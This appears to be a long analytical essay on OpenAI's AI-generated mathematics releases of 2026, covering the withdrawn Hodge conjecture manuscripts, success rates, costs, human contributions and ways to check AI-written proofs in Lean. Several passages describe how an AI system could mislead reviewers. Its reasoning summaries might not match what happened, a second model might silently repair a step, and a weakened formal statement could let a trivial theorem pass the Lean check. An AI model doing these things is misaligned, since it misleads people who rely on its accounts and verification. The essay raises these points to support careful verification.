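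The Hodge manuscripts may be another example. OpenAI withdrew all three because of an error, which suggests that they shared an argument or that some relied on the others, though the model could also have made the same mistake independently in each. The prompts would show which happened.

### How often the model succeeded

The model produced 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9.3% if special cases count as successes. OpenAI presents roughly 235 of the problems, or 5.9%, as fully solved. The lower rate is the relevant one for the full Hodge conjecture, because the higher rate would also count a proof of a special case, such as a theorem about K3 surfaces.

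Neither figure is the chance that the model would solve a particular problem. A good specialist could settle some open problems in a month, while nobody has managed to solve others in a century, so an average over 4,000 of them is a poor guide to how the model would do on the hardest ones.

A problem's fame doesn't seem to have been an obstacle. Leech and colleagues compared the release with an AI-made ranking of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics and found apparent proofs for 90. If OpenAI had posed all 500 to the model, that would be a success rate of 18%, about twice the overall rate. The company may have put more effort into famous problems, or the model may do better where there is a large literature to draw on. The literature on cohomology and algebraic cycles is large, but it contains few ways to construct cycles, so a model that mostly recombines known methods would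 have few to work with.

According to the review, 78 of the 372 results the procedure produced (21%) are counterexamples, as the rumoured Hodge result would be.

Two other success rates have circulated. Leech and colleagues cite 45%, from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The account theHigherGeometer (2026), on a social network for mathematicians, repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten August results, which would be a success rate of 2%.

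The 45% can't have come from a comparable list of problems, unless the model became much worse within weeks. The 2% is hearsay from San Francisco that reached the account through a blog. Even if the figure of 500 problems is right, the number solved may be higher than ten. OpenAI described the August results as a selection, and that same month it hinted to mathematicians that its internal models had solved more than a hundred open problems. If a hundred of those solutions came from the 500 problems, the success rate was 20%.

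The figures of 2% in August and 9.3% in October can't be treated as a rise, because a success rate depends on which problems are included, and OpenAI has not published the list of problems the model failed to solve. That list would also show whether the full Hodge conjecture was among the 4,000.

### What a result cost

OpenAI says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the version of its chatbot that uses the most computation on each answer. This figure doesn't show how long the runs took. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that computation at 1 to 20 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and $100 to $1,000.

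The average leaves out failed attempts. If those used as much computation as successful ones, the total was 4,000 × 3 = 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per published result. At the dollar range above, each published result would have cost about $1,100 to $11,000, and the whole project between $400,000 and $4 million.

OpenAI has not confirmed the assumption, and the estimate depends heavily on it. An agent that finds a proof can stop, but one that doesn't may continue until it reaches a limit. If failed attempts took six hours on average, the estimate would be 62 hours per result. If the model usually stopped work on a hopeless problem within an hour, it would be 13. The calculation also assumes one attempt per problem, but OpenAI may have tried some of the "about 4,000 problems" many times.

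It is also unclear which work the three hours include. A finished result requires an argument, a readable manuscript and, for many of the October results, a proof in Lean. Formalizing an argument in Lean can take much longer than finding it.

Even the higher estimates are small compared with the salaries of the mathematicians who had worked on these problems. At such prices, OpenAI could easily have tried dozens of special cases of the Hodge conjecture, so three manuscripts on it would not imply a special project. However, the cost of those three manuscripts can't be determined from an average.

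### How the August results and the Navier–Stokes proof came about

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the August procedure in more detail than the company gave for October. The internal version of Astra found the ten arguments. People and the model then prepared the manuscripts together, after which the model wrote a Lean certificate for each argument. OpenAI also published a narration of the model's thinking for every result.

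The ten problems included the density of sphere packings in high dimensions, the existence of "non-sofic" groups and the difficulty of finding the nearest point in a lattice. None was about algebraic cycles or Hodge classes.

OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000, or $200 each, which is within the range Leech and colleagues give for October. It used the prices it charges developers for Sol, a different model, so the figure would be higher if Astra's tokens cost more. The estimate leaves out the Lean work and probably the failed attempts. If the rumour of 500 problems is right and each attempt cost $200, OpenAI spent $100,000 on the search, or $10,000 for each of the ten results.

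The Navier–Stokes run, by contrast, used roughly 10,000 agents and lasted 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. Scientific American, as quoted by Slashdot, described the run as a collective effort that cost millions of dollars.

Leech and colleagues estimate that an hour of ChatGPT Pro costs at least $33, so 880,000 hours would cost at least $29 million. An agent-hour in that run can't have been equivalent to an hour of Pro. Either the agents were cheaper to run or many of them were idle much of the time. Dollars are therefore a better basis for comparison than agent-hours. A run that cost even $1 million would have cost at least a thousand times as much as the average October result, and about as much as the whole October project might have cost for all 4,000 problems.

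| | August results | Navier–Stokes run | October release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Internal version of Astra | Unreleased, probably the October model | Unreleased and unnamed |
| Agents | Not stated | About 10,000 | One for most results |
| Computing | About $2,000 for ten solutions | 88 hours and millions of dollars | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
| Problems tried | About 500, according to a rumour | One | About 4,000 |
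| Results | 10 | 1 | 372 |

The article about Aeon correctly reports that the agents ran for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, but its claim that the model solved the problem "from scratch" is misleading. The 88 hours don't include the years that people spent finding the approach. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, stresses this earlier human research and asks what should count as an AI discovery.

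The same would be true of a Hodge result. Any work on eightfolds in 2026 could start from Markman's theorem on sixfolds, and a proof found in three hours of computing would rely a good deal on that theorem.

### The exception for the zeta function

OpenAI states in the README that its theorem on the zeros of the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the result needed far more than three hours of computing.

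That is the natural reading, but the exception could also mean that OpenAI used several agents, sent the model further prompts as it worked, let a mathematician steer it, or did some combination of these.

The average limits what the zeta result could have cost only if OpenAI included that result in it. In that case, an average of three hours over 372 results makes a total of 1,116 hours, so no single result can have used more than that. At the rates above, 1,116 hours would cost between $37,000 and $372,000, well short of the millions that OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes. Likewise, if the Hodge manuscripts were in the release and in the average, nobody used a swarm of 10,000 agents to produce them.

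It is unclear whether the Hodge work was also an exception. OpenAI applied the standard procedure to almost all of the results, which suggests that it was not. But the exceptions are unlikely to be a random sample. A company that has just spent millions of dollars on one Millennium problem has strong reason to spend more than usual on the next, and the zeta result is close to the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. The results on elliptic curves are evidence against this pattern, because they are close to the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, also a Millennium problem, and Leech and colleagues do not report that OpenAI treated them as exceptions.

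The way the model was run probably differed between the special cases and the full conjecture. "Prove the conjecture for products of K3 surfaces" is a well-defined problem, like the thousands of others OpenAI posed, and a single agent could have written each of the three manuscripts. If OpenAI came close to something larger in September, as Palazzolo reported, a three-hour run is a less convincing explanation. Staff who expect a solution soon are usually watching an effort still under way, whereas a three-hour run would have succeeded or failed within the day.

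The special cases could also be what remained of an attempt to settle the full conjecture. The zeta theorem looks like that kind of result, since the Riemann hypothesis would imply it. There is no direct evidence that the Hodge manuscripts began this way.

### The prompts and summaries that OpenAI published

In August, OpenAI provided a narration for all ten of its results. With the October release, it published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 results (2.7%). Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the reviews connect any of these ten with the Hodge conjecture.

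A model of this kind writes out its reasoning as it works. The full text, often called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, includes abandoned approaches, failed calculations and the point where an idea first appeared. OpenAI released only summaries of this text. Leech and colleagues object that the company calls these summaries "reasoning traces", a term for the full text.

The model's original reasoning differs from a summary of it as a laboratory notebook differs from a paper's methods section. Whoever writes the summary already knows the outcome, so the steps that led to the proof look important and go in, while the dead ends are cut to a sentence or left out. A lucky guess can end up described as a plan. If a language model writes the summary, it may also produce a plausible account that doesn't match what happened, and a reader without the original can't tell. The original was written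 before anyone knew whether the attempt would succeed, though it isn't a perfect record either, because a model's written reasoning need not reflect everything that influenced its answer.

A reader can check a proof without knowing how long the run took. But a complete record of the run matters for OpenAI's other claims about the results, such as how little help the model had and how original its ideas were, and for disputes over credit. When OpenAI and Buckmaster disagreed over Navier–Stokes, OpenAI could only deny the accusation, and such a record would have been much better evidence.

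A full record would be especially useful for the Hodge manuscripts because they were wrong. It would show whether the error was in the prompt or came from the model, and whether the model expressed doubts about the failed step but left them out of the paper. Omitted doubts would be worth knowing about for the other results too. The dates of the runs could also show whether OpenAI was working on these cases in early September, when it told The New York Times about its progress.

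OpenAI has not published such a record for any result, most likely because competitors could use the full reasoning to train their own models. It presents the ten summaries, the estimate of computing and the number of problems attempted as a step towards scientific openness. These provide more information than an announcement without figures would have.

Outsiders will be able to test part of the account once the model is available. They could give it the ten published prompts and see whether it finds the proofs again in about three hours. They could also ask it for the three withdrawn Hodge theorems, although a model released after October may have learned about the error from the published discussion. A few failures would prove little, because the same model can try a different approach each time it runs. Repeated success from a bare statement of the problem would be good evidence that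 the original prompt didn't need to contain the idea.

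## What OpenAI's mathematicians did, and what they said in November

OpenAI has not described what its staff contributed to the three withdrawn Hodge manuscripts. No remark about the conjecture by a mathematician at the company has turned up in news coverage from November 2026, although a podcast, talk or social media post may contain one. The company and its employees have said more about the August and October results, which gives some idea of how people and the model probably divided the work on the Hodge papers.

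### Which kinds of help matter

Saying that a model found a proof alone means that it supplied every idea in the proof that was not already in the literature. This can be true even if people did a lot of work around the proof. Similarly, a doctoral student still gets credit for a theorem if the adviser chose the problem and corrected the prose, but would normally share the credit if the adviser supplied the key lemma.

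| Human task | Compatible with "the model found it alone" | Weakens the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing problems | Taking known open problems from a list | Choosing a special case because a person already sees a route to it |
| Writing prompts | Stating the problem and giving general instructions | Naming a method that might work |
| Suggesting ideas | Encouraging the model to continue | Any hint specific to the problem |
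| Selecting among outputs | Keeping whichever proof passes a computer check | An expert finding the one good argument among many bad ones |
| Editing manuscripts | Improving the wording and citations | Filling a gap or correcting a step |
| Checking arguments | Giving a verdict after the work is finished | Telling the model which step fails so that it can try again |
| Confirming the statement match | Comparing the Lean theorem with the original problem | Nothing, but if the match fails, the model has not solved the problem |

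Some of the help in the right-hand column would be minor. A prompt that mentions a standard technique helps less than one that outlines the proof. But readers can only tell how much help was given if someone who was there describes it.

### Choosing problems and writing prompts

OpenAI has not said who drew up its list of about 4,000 problems. Most of them probably came from existing collections or from a model, because a small team would struggle to pick that many by hand. Yu Bai of OpenAI also wrote in August about trying a few personal open questions on Astra. The blogger thezvi reproduces that post in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

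A competitor's test provides the best evidence on how much the choice of problem matters. After OpenAI announced its ten August results, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic gave the same ten problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable model, which solved five within 24 hours. According to Alpöge, Fable worked autonomously from a generic prompt, without internet access. The two models found essentially the same argument for only one of the five, Eugène Ehrhart's conjecture about the volume of convex bodies.

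This makes OpenAI's account of its own procedure more believable, since it shows that a model could solve five of the problems without hints. Alpöge had no obvious reason to help OpenAI, though Anthropic benefits from the impression that its models can do such work unaided. But Alpöge also knew that all ten problems were within reach of a current model, which OpenAI's staff had not known when they started. As thezvi argues, Fable could solve some of these problems once people knew where to look. Picking the right ten out of hundreds of candidates is valuable work, whether it is done by a person or with a large computing budget.

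We can learn little from the choice of topic for the Hodge manuscripts, because someone who had read the recent literature could have picked abelian eightfolds and products of K3 surfaces without knowing how to prove the conjecture for them.

The prompts may have contained more. Even a short prompt can help if the person writing it asks for a proof instead of asking whether the statement is true. That person may only be guessing that it is true, but a correct guess saves the model from spending half its effort looking for counterexamples.

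### Suggesting ideas

A finished paper doesn't show which ideas OpenAI's mathematicians suggested, so outsiders have little evidence of what they contributed. For Navier–Stokes, Kakaes wrote in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, that the 10,000 agents were autonomous but worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. "Direction" could mean that the mathematicians set the goal and left the agents to work, or that they read the output for 88 hours and told agents which approaches to drop. The second would be a real mathematical contribution.

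Henry Yuen, a specialist in one of the ten problems, has given the most detailed look at one of the August proofs. The proof concerns games in which two players, who share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate, answer questions from a referee. The problem is how quickly their chance of winning every game falls when they play n at once, if they cannot be sure of winning one. In 2016 Yuen proved that this chance falls at least as fast as a power of n, and OpenAI's model proved that it falls exponentially.

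In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen, a specialist, notes that the new proof starts where the 2016 paper left off and gets further with techniques that operator theorists probably know. Using a published paper this way does not weaken the claim that the model worked alone, since human mathematicians do it all the time. Yuen is more bothered by the document OpenAI supplied about the model's reasoning. As quoted by thezvi, Yuen found a "leap of intuition" in it where the model chooses the central construction, and still did not understand why anyone would have tried that approach.

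A human hint would be hardest to detect in that gap. There is no evidence of one, and models do make such leaps, but the narration goes straight from the problem to the decisive idea, so readers can't tell from it where the idea came from.

### Selecting among outputs

When OpenAI announced its August results, Willison said the company had not disclosed how many problems it had failed on. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, confirmed failures on other major problems but did not say how many. Leaving out the failures makes the model look more reliable than it is, but doesn't change who found the successful proofs.

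Suppose a model makes fifty independent attempts at the same problem, each with a 5% chance of being correct. There is a 92% chance that at least one is correct (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), but on average more than 47 will be wrong. The whole process is still automatic if Lean identifies the correct proof, but if a specialist has to read all fifty to find it, the specialist has done something the model could not, even though the model wrote every line of the proof.

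OpenAI has not said how many attempts it made per problem or how it chose among them. This matters less for results with a complete Lean certificate, because a computer could have made the choice. Without a certificate, a person or another model must have decided that the argument looked good enough to publish. The person or model that approved the three Hodge manuscripts missed an error.

### Editing and checking

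The August and October procedures differ most in how much people worked on the papers. In August, staff wrote up the results with the model, and OpenAI said that the staff took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs. There were only ten results, so they could plausibly have read every proof.

With 722, they could not have done so in any detail within a few weeks. 新智元 reports that, according to the repository's README, the model handled the vast majority of the problems automatically. The exception was the theorem on the zeta function. Staff rigorously reviewed that paper and edited it for readability.

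So human review may explain part or even all of the exception, which Leech and colleagues assumed meant heavier computing. Both explanations could be true, since a company would naturally devote more computing and more review to its most important result.

Staff edited the manuscript closely, so they may also have repaired the proof. The unedited manuscript would show whether they did. A complete Lean certificate can't show this, because Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not who wrote each step.

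The editing seems to have helped readers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) singles out the zeta proof as one that human experts have unpacked, unlike other recent AI proofs. The result's fame is probably the main reason, but a readable paper must have helped. The Unique Games result was also famous, but Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI, and nothing suggests that staff edited it in a similar way. OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

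If the Hodge manuscripts were part of the October release, staff probably did not edit them closely. In that case, the mathematics in them, including the mistake, is more likely to be the model's own, and nobody at OpenAI can have vouched for them as the company did for its August papers.

Outside experts could have filled some of this gap, but OpenAI gave them little time even in August. Lijie Chen of OpenAI sent a write-up of the quantum games proof to Yuen and a few others a couple of days before the announcement. Yuen was busy and had not read it when the results came out. In February, when OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research problems, it had warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

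An expert's verdict on a finished proof would not reduce the model's share of the credit. But if the expert reports that a step fails and the model gets another try, the expert has contributed a little, because knowing where an argument fails is often half the work of repairing it. The 14 October proofs that Leech and colleagues say OpenAI had repaired by 10 October may include such cases. Leech and colleagues consider these repairs normal for research mathematics.

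### Confirming what the Lean code proves

People are hardest to replace in checking that the formal statement matches the intended one, and the evidence that they were involved is also weakest there. OpenAI's August post is inconsistent about who wrote the Lean code. Near the top, OpenAI credits the model with formalizing each argument, but further down, staff write that they helped formalize the proofs.

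The August repository makes the comparison easy for outsiders. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a file that lists twelve main results, with the name of each Lean theorem, its location and the axioms it uses, so a mathematician can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. But the file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", so the only review it records is by AI agents, though staff may also have compared the statements. For the October release, Leech and colleagues found that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched.

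One OpenAI mathematician, Boris Alexeev, is named in connection with formal proofs, but the theorem was someone else's. In August Alpöge announced that Claude had found a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which is a way of covering the sphere with complex coordinates that fit together smoothly. Mathematicians had been trying since 1947 to find one or prove that none existed. Kakaes reports that Alexeev then formally proved a version of the statement.

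Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford University, told Kakaes that this had made mathematicians confident that the statement was correct, but that they had only begun to work out how the formal proof related to Alpöge's. A Hodge proof would raise the same difficulty, because even a perfect Lean proof might follow a different route from the paper and so confirm the theorem without confirming the paper's argument.

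### Credit without names

OpenAI's policy on credit makes it harder to tell who did these tasks. In August the company argued that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and the nature of human intellectual work. This reasonably answers Wilton's complaint that the October papers have no authors, but it does not explain why OpenAI does not name the people who did the human part of the work. Many scientific journals print a note on who contributed what, and OpenAI could do the same without calling anyone an author.

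There is no public record of which employees worked on the Hodge conjecture. Bai, Brown, Chen, Alexeev and Su spoke about or worked on other results, but none has a known connection to the three manuscripts.

### What staff have said

No remarks by OpenAI's mathematicians about the October results in general have been found in the November news coverage, either. On 11 November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* put the share of October results released with formal proofs at about a third, a new figure that the mathematicians could usefully explain. A month earlier, Leech and colleagues had counted complete certificates for 42%. The two counts probably used different rules.

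The closest that any named staff member came to discussing the Hodge conjecture was in August, when Brown mentioned the failures on other major problems and added, "Sadly no Millennium Prize problems (yet)." Brown also said that OpenAI had not spent a lot on each problem and could use far more computing. The Navier–Stokes run soon showed that a larger budget could achieve more.

Brown's remark implies that OpenAI had no solution to the Hodge conjecture in August. Jiemian News reported on 17 September that employees expected one soon. Their optimism was therefore probably based on a few weeks of progress. Brown did not list the problems that the model had failed on, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had tried the conjecture by August.

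新智元 repeats an anonymous, second-hand claim that some OpenAI engineers privately agreed in October that classical mathematics was dead and that AI would end most professional mathematicians' careers. Even if the claim is accurate, the engineers were making a prediction about a profession, and they may know little about algebraic geometry.

OpenAI's mathematicians are the best witnesses to what happened, because they have seen the prompts, the failed attempts and the drafts. But they work for a company that benefits when people believe its model needs no help, and they may not be free to discuss unreleased work. Brown's admission of failures is more credible than praise would be, because it did not benefit the company. Chen's part in August is well supported because the account comes from Yuen, who received the write-up and does not work for OpenAI.

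A future staff statement about the Hodge work would be most useful if it were specific enough to test. If an employee said that the eightfold manuscript came from a two-sentence prompt, OpenAI could publish the prompt for others to try. An outside geometer who had received a draft before publication could confirm when the draft existed and whether anyone had asked for corrections. A general assurance that the model did everything itself would add little to what OpenAI has already said about the October release.

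## How to check an AI-written proof of this kind

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on the Hodge conjecture, but a fourth is still in its repository. The fourth contains a claimed proof, generated by OpenAI's model, of the conjecture for every abelian variety with complex multiplication. All four came out in the October release as part of result family 032, according to 机器之心's *刚刚，OpenAI撤回了三篇AI数学论文，竟是因为符号写错了* (2026), a report on OpenAI's first log of corrections.

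There is a Hodge manuscript to check, although it concerns a special case of the conjecture. The checks below are ordered from those that take a few minutes to those that take specialists weeks or longer.

### Find the exact theorem

Titles can leave out conditions, and headlines usually do, so the place to check the claim is the numbered theorem in the paper's introduction, along with any assumptions that come before it. In the remaining manuscript, the theorem should amount to the statement that every Hodge class on a complex abelian variety with complex multiplication is the class of an algebraic cycle with rational coefficients.

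The elliptic curve with τ = i has complex multiplication, a property that also exists in higher dimensions. An abelian variety of dimension g has it if 2g independent symmetries commute with one another, the largest number possible. The fourfold on which Mumford found the first unexpected Hodge classes has complex multiplication, as Cao mentions. Markman has since settled dimension four and, according to van Geemen and Rapagnetta, dimension five, so the claim is new only from dimension six.

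A qualifier in a theorem's statement can greatly change its scope. For example, a theorem about a "very general" abelian variety allows countably many families of exceptions. There are only countably many abelian varieties with complex multiplication, so such a theorem might not cover any of them.

### Compare it with the full conjecture

The full conjecture covers all smooth projective complex varieties, most of which are not abelian. Even among abelian varieties, complex multiplication is rare. Abelian fourfolds come in ten-dimensional families, and those with complex multiplication are single points in these families, spread densely like the fractions on a number line.

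That density does not by itself prove the conjecture for the remaining abelian varieties. Each has neighbours for which the conjecture would be known, but an algebraic cycle on one variety can disappear when the equations change slightly. Markman's hardest step was to show that a particular sheaf survives such changes, and a theorem about isolated points does not provide anything similar.

If correct, the claim would still be a major theorem. James Milne proved in 1999 that the Hodge conjecture for these varieties implies the Tate conjecture for abelian varieties over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements.

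In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI says that on 1 September it heard rumours about two Millennium problems and began trying its internal model on all the open ones. Those problems include the full Hodge conjecture. Five weeks later OpenAI published a special case, which suggests that it had no full solution it was willing to publish.

### List the results it relies on

A proof fails if it relies on a false theorem. Old theorems that many people have applied are rarely a problem, but recent preprints and other manuscripts from the same release deserve more suspicion.

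For example, the October proof about polynomial equations with solutions in fractions builds on two other new results, one about elliptic curves and the other about a part of number theory called modularity. Leech and colleagues point out that nobody had confirmed either result. If each of the three papers had a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that the final theorem has a complete proof would be 0.9³, or about 73%.

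OpenAI's withdrawn Hodge papers show how one mistake can spread. In a key argument, the paper on eightfolds gave a geometric operation the sign +1, but by the paper's own conventions the sign was −1. With the wrong sign, the contributions to a count cancelled, giving the total of zero that a classical theorem required. With the right sign, the total is not zero, so the theorem does not apply and the construction that follows is unsupported. The two papers involving K3 surfaces used the same construction, and OpenAI withdrew them as well.

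The fourth paper deserves a careful look for the same reason. In 1992 Yves André proved that all Hodge classes on abelian varieties with complex multiplication come from Weil classes (in a somewhat broader sense of the term) on abelian varieties of "split" type. The withdrawn paper concerned Weil classes on split eightfolds, and a proof of the fourth paper's theorem could easily involve classes of the same kind.

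OpenAI named only the two K3 papers as dependent on the faulty construction, and 机器之心 reports that the new version of the fourth paper differs only in its citations. Deleting the citation of the eightfold paper would leave a gap if the old version used that paper to justify a step, but not if it mentioned it only as background. A reader can compare the versions to find out.

### Look for a Lean certificate

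A Lean certificate removes most of the worry about sign errors. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks the proof against the theorem as typed, and noze stresses that the check is the same whether a mathematician, a student or a language model wrote the proof. A complete certificate would have ruled out the eightfold error.

A claim that a Lean proof is complete needs checking, because Lean lets an author type "sorry" in place of a missing argument and accepts the rest of the file with a warning. The repository for OpenAI's August results reported no such gaps, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

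An author can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. A single command lists all the axioms a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. Extra axioms would be especially tempting in a paper on the Hodge conjecture, since the argument may use long theorems that nobody has put into Lean. Assuming Markman's theorem this way would be acceptable if the author disclosed it, but the result would then depend on Markman's proof as well as the Lean check.

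By 8 October, OpenAI counted 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts (42%) as having a certificate for their main result. 机器之心 explains that its earlier figure of about 60% counted every result family with at least one Lean proof, so 42% is the better estimate of the chance that a randomly chosen manuscript's main result has a certificate.

机器之心 does not mention a certificate for the paper on complex multiplication. The paper probably has none, because newspapers still described the proof as unconfirmed in late November.

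A missing certificate used to mean little, since writing one could take years, but that is changing quickly. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. If a famous AI-written proof goes many months without a certificate, readers will reasonably ask why. For the Hodge conjecture, the reason may simply be that the statement itself is hard to write in Lean.

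### Test the statement match

Some theorems take more work than others to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one. For the result on the zeta function, Leech and colleagues found a nine-line formal statement that uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Other people wrote that definition for other purposes, so a mistake that happens to help OpenAI is unlikely.

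A Hodge theorem needs more definitions, and an error in any of them could make the theorem easier than the real one.

| Part of the statement | What Lean must define | A mistake that would help the prover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The variety | Smooth, projective and complex | Conditions that contradict each other, so that no variety satisfies them |
| Hodge class | A rational class of type (p,p) | An extra condition that excludes the difficult classes |
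| Algebraic cycle | A rational combination of subvarieties | Allowing shapes that polynomial equations do not define |
| Class of a cycle | The standard map to cohomology | Asking only that some linear map reaches every Hodge class |

The mistake with cycles is the easiest to picture. Suppose the Lean text allowed any smooth real surface inside E × E where it should have required a complex curve. For τ = i, the extra Hodge class is dx₁∧dx₂ + dy₁∧dy₂. The real surface where x₁ = x₂ = 0 is a torus with class dx₁∧dx₂, up to sign, and the one where y₁ = y₂ = 0 has class dy₁∧dy₂. Adding them with suitable signs gives the Hodge class, although neither torus is a complex curve. The correct proof needed the graph of multiplication by i, which is a complex curve.

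The same trick works on every smooth projective variety. René Thom proved in the 1950s that some multiple of any whole-number homology class comes from a smooth submanifold. A statement labeled "the Hodge conjecture" but built on the wrong definition would therefore follow from Thom's theorem, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

By November 2026, Lean's libraries contained a good part of what is needed to state the Hodge conjecture correctly. Quanta Magazine reported that the startup Axiom Math had formalized the Stacks Project, a huge open textbook of algebraic geometry, and the Weil conjectures, which concern varieties over finite fields. Independent experts were satisfied with the work. The textbook covers varieties, subvarieties and cycles, which make up the algebraic half of the conjecture.

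The other half is the topology of the complex points and the splitting of cohomology into types. The Weil conjectures do not need it, and the libraries that Quanta Magazine lists do not include Hodge classes or the map from cycles to the cohomology of a complex variety. A certificate for a Hodge manuscript would therefore probably have to include its own definitions, and a checker should read those first.

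The definitions may not look like the ones in textbooks. A Hodge class in H²ᵖ has pieces with exactly p dz factors, but a Lean author could require only that every piece have at least p. This is enough because a rational class equals its own complex conjugate, and conjugation swaps dz with dz̄, so every piece must also have at least p dz̄ factors. Each piece has 2p factors in all, so it must have exactly p of each. An author could also avoid subvarieties by using the Chern character, a standard invariant of algebraic vector bundles, because its components span the same rational classes as algebraic cycles.

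Both shortcuts are legitimate, but a checker who does not know why might report them as errors. Worse, the checker might get used to unfamiliar definitions and accept a wrong one. The best protection is a set of small Lean proofs that the definitions give known answers. For E × E, the definitions should give a second cohomology of dimension 6, with Hodge classes of rank 3 for most τ and 4 for τ = i. The false definition of cycles would fail a test of whether the torus x₁ = x₂ = 0 counts as a subvariety.

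#### The Connes conjecture

Alain Connes's rigidity conjecture, which OpenAI's model disproved in August, poses a similar problem in another field. Every group has an associated algebra of operators, called its group von Neumann algebra. Connes conjectured that this algebra determines the group if the group is infinite, every element other than the identity has infinitely many conjugates, and the group has Kazhdan's property (T), a strong form of rigidity.

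MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* describes the counterexample, an infinite list of groups that satisfy both conditions and have the same algebra, though no two are isomorphic.

Almost all the difficulty lies in property (T). Without that requirement, the result would follow from a theorem Connes proved in 1976, which implies that all countably infinite amenable groups in which every non-identity element has infinitely many conjugates have the same algebra. Infinite amenable groups never have property (T), but if a faulty Lean definition of the property admitted some of them, the certificate could prove only what already follows from Connes's theorem.

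A checker should start with the definition of property (T), and could ask for a short Lean proof that the integers, the simplest infinite amenable group, do not satisfy it. The checker should also examine how the algebra and "the same" are defined. OpenAI used the same model for the paper and the Lean code, so both may contain the same misunderstanding.

#### The Navier–Stokes problem

For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI says, as quoted by Willison, that agents running the internal model reached a solution on 5 September and that a different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. A second model might catch errors that the first one missed, but it might also repair a step without reporting the change, or prove a slightly different statement because that one was easier. A reader should therefore compare the written theorem with the Lean version line by line,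 including the conditions.

The condition on the outside force shows how much a few words can matter. OpenAI's theorem is that a fluid can develop infinite speeds even when the force acting on it is smooth. Suppose someone invents a smooth, incompressible flow whose speed becomes infinite at noon. Putting this flow into the equations leaves a remainder, which they can call the outside force. This force is smooth at every moment before noon, and finding it takes no real work.

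The prize problem rules this out by requiring the force to stay smooth at noon and afterwards. A Lean statement that required smoothness only until the speeds become infinite would be true but almost worthless. The certificate for this easy theorem would look just like one for the hard theorem, because Lean does not check which theorem the author meant to prove.

The Hodge conjecture has conditions of the same kind. Zucker's examples show that it is false without the condition "projective", so a supposed proof that never uses this condition must either contain an error or use definitions that change the problem.

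### Read the revision history

OpenAI logs corrections in the repository's history.md file. The first entry concerns the three Hodge papers, which OpenAI withdrew on 7 October, less than 24 hours after publishing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

| Change recorded by 8 October | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Manuscripts withdrawn | 3 |
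| Manuscripts with repaired proofs, corrected claims or clarified assumptions | 14 |
| Manuscripts with updated citations | 13 |
| Lean formalizations added | 6 |
| Supplementary results added | 5 |

Three of the 722 papers had been withdrawn, or 0.4%. That figure does not measure the error rate, because it counts only errors that somebody had found and OpenAI had acknowledged, and hardly anyone had read the papers by then.

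机器之心 notes that almost none of the papers OpenAI withdrew or substantially changed had Lean proofs. This is expected, but the evidence is weaker than the total of 17 papers suggests, because the problems came in clusters. All three withdrawals trace back to one sign error. Of the 14 revised papers, six concern one area of complex geometry and four concern models in statistical physics, so the papers in each group may also have shared errors.

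Anyone who wants to use a lemma from a paper with a Lean certificate has to check whether the Lean proof includes that lemma, because the certificate may cover only the main theorem. Result family 342, for example, contains a proof of a conjecture of Simon Donaldson's in symplectic geometry, and its main theorem has a Lean certificate. The paper also contained a stronger side result that was false in general. In a revision, OpenAI narrowed that result to a particular case and added an example where the general version fails. The error did not affect the certificate, which covered only the main theorem.

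The log also records a change that could mislead anyone citing the Hodge papers. OpenAI first named family 032 for its results on K3 surfaces. After the withdrawals, it changed the title to refer to the rational Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties with complex multiplication. An article from 7 October and one from 9 October may therefore use the same number for different claims. OpenAI keeps the withdrawn papers available through archive links. It says that it is withdrawing the proofs, not declaring the statements false, which is correct because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

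The eightfold paper is dated 18 September, one day after Palazzolo reported that OpenAI was close to solving the conjecture. If the date is accurate, OpenAI had almost three weeks to find the error before publication, and the error became known within about a day of publication. The company has not said who found it. If an outside geometer found it that quickly, that would be good evidence for the value of publication, but if an internal check found it, that would raise the question of why OpenAI had not run the check earlier.

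### Look for expert review

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion". Checking the paper on complex multiplication has been slow. On 28 November the Russian online newspaper Век, summarizing a Financial Times article from the same day, reported that nobody had conclusively confirmed the proof.

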